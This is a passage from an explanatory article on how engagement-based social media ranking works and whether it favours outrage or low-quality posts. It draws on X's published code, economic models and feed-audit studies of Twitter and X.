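# Engagement Ranking, Viral Spread and Addictive Feeds: Can Social Media Ranking Favour Quality?

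## How does a feed decide what to show?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X shows when someone opens it. On most large platforms, software orders the list separately for each user. It estimates how likely the user is to click on, like, comment on, share or spend time watching each available post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. Researchers call this engagement-based ranking and the software a recommender system. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

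Critics say this kind of ranking rewards rumour and outrage and keeps people scrolling longer than they would choose. Platforms report that people come back more often to a ranked feed than to a chronological one. Both claims can be true, and to weigh them readers need to know something about what the software computes.

### From newest first to predicted engagement

Recommender systems are older than social media. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop, begins their history in the mid-1990s with GroupLens. This system asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with one keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. It was hard to get people to rate everything they read, so designers turned to what users did anyway, at first clicks and purchases, and later a weighted mix of clicks, comments and watch time.

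Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Facebook and LinkedIn also made the switch. YouTube had already moved in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. In 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described TikTok as almost purely algorithm-driven in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. X still offers the older approach as an option, in a separate "Following" feed beside its main one (R Street Institute, 2025).

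Platforms moved from chronological to ranked feeds largely because people use the apps more when feeds are ranked. Several platforms have kept a random group of users, called a holdout, on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. These users spend substantially less time on the app and return less often. Cunningham and colleagues report that people in Twitter's holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the "chronological" groups usually kept some quality filters and variety rules, and everyone else had the full production system, which has many other ingredients.

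### From a pool of posts to a feed

X's published code gives a close view of one current system. The company put it online on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and revised it in May. In August it added the filters and the ranking weights, according to the TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Nobody outside the company can confirm that its servers run exactly this code. Mick, an outside reader, found at least one switch missing from the early-December release (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

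When a user opens the app, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across the whole platform. One neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The software then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

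Next, a larger network predicts what this user would do with each candidate. It is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which X adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. The documentation that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen predictions per post. Eleven are probabilities of ordinary engagement: that the user will like the post, reply, repost, quote, click, open the author's profile, watch the video, expand the photo, share, linger, or follow the author. The other four are probabilities that the user will show annoyance by tapping "not interested", muting, blocking or reporting. The list has grown since, but counts differ. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, gives about sixty predictions, while Mick counted 31 scores in December. The network evaluates each post separately, so the other candidates in the batch don't affect a post's predictions.

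The third step turns the predictions into one number. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the value function. Many platforms also include a score for the quality of the post itself, which gives the general form

score = Σ (wₐ × pₐ) + v × q

where pₐ is the predicted probability that this user takes action *a* on this post, wₐ is the weight on that action, q is the post's quality score and v is the weight on quality. The probabilities differ from user to user. The quality score does not.

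Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 5, and must rank two posts for one user.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Engagement part of score | Quality (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rumour | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Careful explainer | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The rumour's engagement score is 1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.32, twice the explainer's. This user is more likely to *like* the explainer but more likely to comment on or share the rumour, and comments and shares carry heavier weights. If the score also includes quality with weight v, the two posts tie when 0.32 + 0.2v = 0.16 + 0.8v, which happens at v ≈ 0.27. Any larger v puts the explainer first. Raising the weight on a like from 1 to anything above about 6.3 would also put the explainer first, with no quality term. Leaving quality out is the same as setting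 v to zero, so it is also a choice of weight.

Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, listed X's weights in August as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights were −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies a prediction about what this viewer will do, and the formula doesn't count what other people have already done. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a very large weight to affect the score. The article described some of the weights as points per action, and some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which JOPR explains is a misreading.

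If we treat a comment as a reply and a share as a repost, those weights give the rumour a score of 0.255 and the explainer 0.10. The gap of 0.155 is almost the same as before, but it would nearly disappear if the model estimated this viewer's chance of reporting the rumour to be just 1 in 1,500 higher than the chance of reporting the explainer.

X's staff choose these weights and keep retuning them. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code still uses an engineer-tuned weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, and that the transformer does "all the heavy lifting", which holds for the predictions but not for this sum. Mick followed the weight on "not interested" through four changes, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, when the weight on a like was 0.708. Nikita Bier, X's former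 head of product, wrote that X had boosted the reply prediction for friends' posts because angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. His post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). In the code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other.

Most platforms want the weights that bring users back over the long run, but they have trouble finding them and there is no agreed method. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations, because each experiment needs many users and a long time, while estimates from past usage mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users.

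Outsiders can't work out a post's reach from the ranking weights alone. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called this a big deal but warned against treating a post's score as a measure of its reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how users and the ranking responded to each other. He also welcomed the apparent absence of a term for time spent looking at a post, because people cannot help staring at trash they would never share. X's 2026 formula does include such a term, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second.

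The last step adjusts the scores and applies rules. Nearly all recommender systems score posts one at a time, as Partnership on AI points out, so ranking by score alone could fill the top ten places with posts about a single news story. JOPR describes several ways X's August code counters this. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Another routine weighs a post's score against its similarity to other candidate posts. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to around fifteenth place. The software then selects 50 posts, checks them against rules on spam, violence and similar content, and shows 35. Those checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow,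 so X can show a post to its author's followers and withhold it from everyone else.

### What platforms measure

Arguments over feeds depend on a few measurements, which Cunningham and colleagues defined with help from staff at seven platforms. Engagement is any recorded action on a post, including time spent looking at it. Retention is whether users come back to the platform, and companies usually track it as the number of people active each day or month. Because retention is measured for each user rather than each post, ranking formulas mostly use predicted engagement as a stand-in for it.

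A quality signal scores a post on something clearly good or bad, such as how informative it is, how toxic it is or how likely it is to be spam, and the score is the same for every viewer. Some scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on raters' judgements, and the rest from simple rules. Platforms that gave these signals weight have often seen retention rise in the long run. A signal can also adjust an existing term in the ranking formula instead of adding a new one. For example, X now labels posts that fish for replies and says it gives them no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the penalty had taken effect.

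An item-level survey asks a user about one post, for example whether it was worth their time. Only a small random sample of users see the question, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It can then include the predicted answer in the value function with its own weight. The predictions are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Random sampling still has an advantage, because a small fraction of users produces most of the engagement and a random survey also reaches the others.

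User controls are settings that change what a person sees later, such as following an account, muting a word or tapping "see less like this". A like counts as engagement because it is a social gesture visible to others and does not directly set what the feed shows. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two percent of users adjust any control other than the follow button, so nearly everyone gets the default ranking.

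### What it means to "maximize" engagement

"Platforms maximize engagement" sounds like a single claim. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a number.

| Level | How the company uses the number | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall target for the firm or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
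| Team goal | Change over 6 to 12 months against a holdout without the team's new features | Views, daily active users, quality |
| Launch test | Result of a one- to two-week experiment that informs whether a feature ships | Clicks, views, quality |
| Ranking weight | Prediction inside the value function | Probability of a click, predicted quality |

The claim that feeds maximise engagement is close to literally true of the ranking weights, but it is often misleading about the company's goal. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leadership cares most about long-run retention and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for it.

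A company's long-run goal, its launch tests and its ranking formula can conflict. When YouTube added watch time to its objective in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention rose later. A two-week launch test that counted only clicks would have made the change look like a mistake, even though it was right by the company's own long-run measure. This difference also matters to critics and regulators, because an executive can truthfully deny that the company's goal is to maximize clicks while its ranking formula rewards them on every request.

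### Viral posts, engaging posts and absorbing apps

Virality, engagement and compulsive use are different things, though public argument about feeds tends to treat them as one problem. Virality is spread through chains of resharing. Someone passes a post to their followers, some of them pass it on, and soon most of the people seeing it have no connection with the author. Engagement is one viewer's response to one post. People may watch a cooking video to the end and never reshare it, so it engages them without going viral. On X or TikTok, such a video can still reach a very large audience because the retrieval step delivers it directly to strangers.

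An app can also be hard to put down when no post in it stands out. Someone who opens it for a minute and stays for an hour may not remember anything they saw. Features outside the ranking, such as endless scrolling, may have done as much to keep them there as any post. The value function acts most directly on engagement, since it scores one post for one viewer. It affects virality mainly through the weights on predicted shares and reposts. A platform that cut those weights to zero would probably slow the spread of rumours, but it could still keep people watching videos for longer than they intended.

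## Why might ranking by engagement favour extreme or low-quality posts?

Engagement ranking gives higher scores to posts that attract clicks, comments and shares. Its formulas contain no term for extremity or falsehood, so if ranked feeds favour extreme or poor posts, something must connect those traits to engagement. Researchers have proposed several connections, and more than one can operate at a time. Each depends on its own assumptions about users, publishers or platforms, and under different assumptions some of the same models predict that engagement ranking does good.

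### Selecting on an imperfect measure

A feed ranked by engagement shows each user a tiny share of the available posts. Any trait even loosely correlated with high engagement will therefore be more common in the feed than among all available posts.

Suppose that engagement and quality are both normally distributed across posts, with a correlation of −0.2. This relationship is weak, since engagement would account for only 4% of the variation in quality. If the platform shows the top 1% of posts by engagement, those posts average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in engagement. Their average quality is therefore −0.2 × 2.67, or about 0.53 standard deviations below the mean, and roughly 71% of them are worse than the typical post.

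The correlation of −0.2 is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. Its sign matters because a correlation of +0.2 would put the same posts 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. Cunningham thinks the sign is negative on many platforms, where the posts with the most engagement are often clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation. Such posts get clicks but put people off the platform. Cunningham treats nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech separately, as "sensitive" content. These posts also get engagement, but they tend to keep users coming back, and users asked about them often respond fairly positively. A platform that cares only about retention therefore has a reason to demote clickbait but not hate speech.

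The same arithmetic suggests that a platform could correct this with little loss of engagement. If the platform could measure quality perfectly and gave it one-fifth of the weight of engagement (both in standard deviations), the top 1% of posts would return to average quality. Their average engagement would fall only from 2.67 to 2.61 standard deviations above the mean. Quality scores are noisy in practice, so the correction would be less complete.

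### Does toxic content raise engagement?

The selection argument needs evidence that bad posts attract engagement. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, cite a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. He observed that posts get more engagement, on average, the closer they come to breaking a platform's rules, even when people later say they disliked them. This is only a correlation, and such posts may get more engagement because they cover more gripping subjects or come from people with larger followings.

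Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the causal claim without needing the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a desktop computer. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, who were not told, and it continued for six weeks. It hid any post, comment or reply that, according to a classifier's estimate, more than three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen and made the rest of their feed and comments 73% less toxic on average than the control group's.

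People used the platforms less when toxic content disappeared from their feeds. An index combining time spent, posts viewed, reactions, advertising views and similar measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Some components fell more, with time on Facebook down by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and advertisements seen there down by 27%. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so seeing toxic content seems to make what people write more toxic.

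One weakness of the design is that the control group had nothing hidden. Hiding 7% of a feed's content also makes the feed shorter, and a third group that lost a random 7% would have shown how much that matters. A separate survey experiment by the same researchers helps address this weakness. They showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so.

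Two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, found no such effect. In the second and stronger trial, Grüning and Katsaros followed 100,000 people for 60 days after Nextdoor began filtering offensive posts and comments from half of their feeds. The filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but visits, posts viewed and posts written did not detectably change. The trial could have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the browser study.

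The results may be compatible, because Nextdoor had so little to remove. Only about 0.06% of the posts the control group viewed were offensive, and the filter used a much stricter definition of toxicity than the browser extension did. Nextdoor members also post under their real names to people who live nearby. Together, the studies suggest that toxic content can hold attention where it is common, but they don't show how large the effect would be on other platforms.

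### One user, two sets of preferences

People may engage with a post and still wish they had not seen it. In the survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked people how much money they would want for reading more posts of the same kind. There were signs that people wanted more money for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, which suggests that reading it was unpleasant. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted. Clicks may therefore be a poor guide to what people value, and a worse guide for some posts than for others.

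Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this gap formally. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping the host would take them away.

In the model, each user consists of an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every post, the impulsive self reacts first. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe the situation:

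- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one post takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives

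expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user opens the app only if the expected net benefit is positive. Moreishness lengthens the session but reduces that benefit. The table gives examples for posts with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Posts on offer | p | q | Session length (posts) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
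| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains nothing from the visit in one and twice as much as at the start in the other. A platform that records only session length can't tell these feeds apart. If it can adjust only moreishness, and keeps whatever change makes sessions longer, it ends up at the row where the benefit is zero. Another step in the same direction makes the user quit altogether, even though sessions had been getting longer until then.

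Moreish posts can also be better posts. Kleinberg and colleagues model a case where value and moreishness rise together. If value rises fast enough, the user's benefit at first increases with engagement, then falls as engagement keeps rising. At maximum engagement, the user again gets no benefit.

The platform in this model wants to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes their behaviour shows what they prefer. In other models, platforms choose addictiveness over quality because it is more profitable. Tracking retention instead of session length would help less than one might expect, since the user in the model keeps coming back until the benefit has gone completely. Real users differ from one another, so a real platform would probably lose users gradually before any collapse.

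The model depends heavily on treating the reflective self as the real person. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and feels mildly guilty afterwards might object to that. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and it leaves out habit, in which past use changes what people want later. It explains why feeds would fill with posts that leave users wanting more, but it doesn't directly explain extremism. Other evidence, such as the toxicity experiments, is needed to show that these posts are sometimes hateful.

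### Popularity and position

The discussion so far has treated each user separately. On a platform, what some people click affects what others see, so a post's success may not reflect its quality even when everyone has good taste.

The classic demonstration is Music Lab, a website that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). About 14,000 visitors listened to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site divided the other visitors among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

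Salganik and his co-authors measured a song's quality by its downloads in the group without counts. In the worlds with counts, the hits were bigger and harder to predict, with different songs becoming hits in different worlds. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but results for the rest varied widely. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

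Music Lab shows that early popularity makes a song's success depend more on luck, but it doesn't show that popularity ranking favours bad songs. For that to happen, the people who supply the early popularity would have to be unusual in some way. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026), presents a model in which these people are unusual.

Users in this model want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their opinions and the available news items both scatter around the truth in a bell curve. Before clicking, a user can see only which side an item is on. Most users prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or resharing, but only if it lies within half a standard deviation of the user's opinion.

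The crucial assumption is that people with extreme opinions highlight more. In the simplest version of the formula, someone exactly in the middle never highlights anything. Someone one standard deviation from the middle has a 39% chance of being a person who highlights at all, and someone two standard deviations away has an 86% chance.

The platform gives an item one point for each click and a further η points for each highlight, then ranks items by their totals. In the long run, the clicks on items at position *y* are proportional to

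(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of items at that position and μ(y) is how readily their readers highlight them. When η is zero, clicks simply follow supply, and most go to items near the truth. As η rises, the highlights count for more. Since these come mostly from people on the two wings, the clicks start to form two humps with a dip in the middle, where the truth is. When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, their index of polarization (the distance between what the two sides read) rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Their index of misinformation, the average distance between what people read and the truth, rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

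Total engagement also rises with η, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to set the weight high. The model does not include anyone who tries to mislead others.

If people in the middle highlight as readily as people at the extremes, the result reverses. More people are near the truth than far from it, so their likes push accurate items up, and a higher η then *reduces* both polarization and misinformation. Germano and colleagues think this describes recommendations for films or restaurants better than politics. They rely partly on a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million Facebook users in the United States. In that study, shares of political and other hard news were concentrated at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. The model is therefore a better argument against weighting political reshares heavily than against engagement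 ranking in general.

Germano and colleagues also consider a ranking that gives more weight to clicks from a user's own side. This raises engagement and polarization but has little effect on misinformation, because it mostly swaps one side's inaccurate items for the other's. They suggest taxing platforms for each like or reshare, which would make a high η less profitable.

The model's ranking is much cruder than a current one because it sorts items by total popularity instead of predicting what each viewer will do. The networks that make such predictions learn from past engagement, so very active users could still shape what quieter users see. The model can't show how strong that influence would be.

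### Publishers and parties adapt

Publishers notice what a feed rewards and write more of it, whereas all of the arguments above treat the supply of posts as fixed. The best-known example is Facebook's News Feed change of January 2018, which the company presented as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg said that product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and aim for interaction between people. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said that news people shared and discussed would gain distribution, while news they only read would lose it.

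Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal*, who obtained internal Facebook documents in 2021, reported that Facebook's ranking formula gave a like one point, a reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook also predicted what would happen after a reshare. According to documents that Germano and colleagues quote, the formula gave a newspaper or politician little credit for posts the viewer would only like, so these accounts could score mainly by posting things that viewers would reshare and that the viewers' friends would then react to, comment on or reshare again.

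Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's own researchers had concluded that publishers and political parties responded by moving towards outrage and sensationalism. Parties in several European countries had complained to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. An executive at BuzzFeed, an online publisher, warned Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was doing best and that staff felt pressure to make more of it.

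Most of these accounts come from people who had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figures are an estimate by the party's staff. The complaints are still notable because the parties were describing a strategy that worked, and some of them disliked it. Ordinary ranking tests would also have trouble detecting such an effect, because they give two groups of users different rankings of the same pool of posts. If a new formula changes what publishers write, the pool changes for both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect.

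Germano and colleagues used surveys from before and after the change to look for effects on the public. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, using 26,558 interviews between June 2017 and June 2018. After the change, the share of the first group placing themselves outside the political centre rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the second, from a base of 36%. Affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards its rivals, also grew. The paper's text gives the increase as 0.9 standard deviations, but its estimates imply about 0.12. In the United States, the share of Facebook users calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points relative to users of other social media, from a base of 19%.

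The Italian comparison is fragile because Italy held a general election in March 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to it differently from people who follow it on television. Germano and colleagues get slightly larger estimates when they leave out the months up to the election, which makes a campaign effect less likely, but the result could still have had a lasting effect. The survey also had no question about Facebook, so they used data on internet use instead. The American surveys did include one, but they were few and irregular, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand.

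### Does the shape of the network matter more?

A rival explanation attributes less of the problem to the ranking rule and more to who can reach whom. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to vary the two separately, which no one can do on a real platform.

The researchers built four simplified networks. In the Reddit-like network, posts stayed inside groups. In the Twitter-like network, they travelled from users to their followers. The Facebook-like network combined friends, groups and pages, and in the TikTok-like network every post could reach everyone. The researchers ran each network ten times with a newest-first feed and ten times with a feed that put the most reshared posts on top. Each post had a quality between −1 and +1.

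| Simulated network | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity made no difference on the first network, helped a little on the next two and made the last much worse. The simulated users reshare a post only if it meets their personal standard of quality. On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like networks, a post has to pass through many such users before it becomes popular, so popularity partly reflects quality. On the TikTok-like network, the earliest posts filled everyone's feed and stayed there, so only 0.2% of posts were ever seen, compared with 16.9% under newest-first. As in the Music Lab experiment, but to a greater degree, success depended on which posts happened to come first. The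 winning posts were therefore not reliably bad, and average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that a platform's structure affects quality more than its algorithm does. Their simulation makes it plausible that the same ranking rule could help on one platform and do damage on another. It gives much weaker support to the idea that reformers should focus on structure first, because several of the results depend on how the researchers set it up.

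The Reddit-like network had 10,000 users but only 2,000 group memberships, and under either rule less than 1% of posts reached a reader, so the algorithm had almost nothing to rank and could make little difference. The collapse on the TikTok-like network happens only if old posts keep their place indefinitely, whereas X, for one, filters them out. Real TikTok feeds are also personalized, and the simulated ones were not. Most importantly, the simulated users reshare only what they consider good enough. This rules out the possibility that worries critics most, that people pass on rumours and insults *because* of what makes them bad. The simulation therefore can't test whether engagement and quality diverge. Audits of real feeds can, because they record what platforms showed people.

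## Do real feeds amplify divisive and low-quality posts?

Researchers audit a feed by comparing the posts a platform picked for someone with other posts that person could have seen, usually in a chronological feed. Any amplification they report is relative to that second set. By this measure, engagement ranking on Twitter and Bluesky showed people angrier or more hostile political posts. There is less evidence about false and untrustworthy posts, and some of it suggests that engagement ranking shows people fewer of them.

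### One person, two feeds

Older studies often found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that doesn't show that ranking promotes them, because people may follow emotional accounts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting each user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users who followed at least 50 accounts and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension copied the top of the ranked feed behind an overlay, so participants couldn't read the tweets yet, while the researchers fetched the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

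Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed in shuffled order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

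| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
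| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium, so most of these effects are small and the difference in political anger is fairly large. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Partisan readers could have misjudged the tweets, so the researchers also had GPT-4 rate them, and its ratings showed differences in the same direction.

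The last two rows of the table show that participants liked the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less. Ranked feeds keep people on the app for longer, so Twitter's was apparently increasing the time people spent there while showing them political tweets they would rather not have seen. Kleinberg and colleagues model this kind of gap between what people spend time on and what they want.

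The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also gave their reactions immediately after each tweet, and those reactions may not have lasted.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If users dislike the political tweets the algorithm picks, a platform could rank by their stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if they did not, and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

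The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the side the reader opposed. The new feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the opposing side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

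A feed built on stated preferences could therefore be calmer and more one-sided at the same time. The simulation can't show how likely this is on a real platform, because it had only twenty tweets per person to choose from and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Someone might welcome a polite argument from an opponent, but the pool may not have contained one. Milli and colleagues also point to earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference instead reduced the extra exposure people got to others of their own race or religion. The results may differ because people who stop to think about it are embarrassed to prefer their own race but not their own party.

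The researchers also tried ranking the less hostile tweet first when a participant wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. Ties were common because each tweet could have only a few possible scores. A platform that predicted preferences on a finer scale would have fewer ties, so it would need to weight hostility separately.

### Which accounts gained reach

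In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same feeds to see which accounts the ranking favoured. They counted how many participants would have seen each account. Because the sample leaned left, they matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They then classified accounts as left- or right-leaning by which participants followed them.

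The ranked feeds concentrated attention on fewer accounts, about 11,800 compared with 22,900 in the chronological feeds. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. The ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds included *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, *The Washington Post*, BBC World and Fox News. None of these outlets was in the top ten of the ranked feeds, which instead included right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec and the Hodgetwins. A 2026 experiment on X likewise found that the algorithm demoted traditional news outlets and showed more posts from activists, according to Nature Asia.

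Right-leaning accounts gained more reach than left-leaning ones, whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts tended to do better if they posted agitating material or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. Accounts tended to do worse if they posted a lot about politics or had a verification badge from before Musk's takeover, when Twitter gave badges to businesses, officials and other notable users. Paying for the new badge made no difference. Once the researchers controlled for Musk's attention, verification and posting style, the right-wing advantage disappeared.

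Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm probably rewarded behaviour, not political stance. This is plausible when the behaviour is posting agitating content, but less convincing when it is attracting Musk's attention. If he replied to people because he shared their politics, controlling for his replies removes part of the political bias in question. His own reach may not have come from engagement ranking. During data collection, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted his tweets by a factor of 1,000. Musk can't be the whole explanation, though. Efstratiou and colleagues also describe an experiment on about two million users by Twitter staff and outside academics, published in 2022, before Musk owned the company. It too found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, but it found no such advantage for extreme groups.

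The ranked feeds were also less politically sorted than the chronological ones. People on the same side saw more of the same accounts in the chronological feed, which showed only accounts they had chosen to follow. The simulated feed of wanted tweets was also more one-sided. Although Twitter's algorithm showed people more hostility, their own choices seem to have done more than the algorithm to surround them with allies.

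### Replies and clashing values on X

In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for their paper *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a browser extension to collect each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and asked participants how important various values were to them. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides basic human values into 19 types, such as caring, tradition and societal security.

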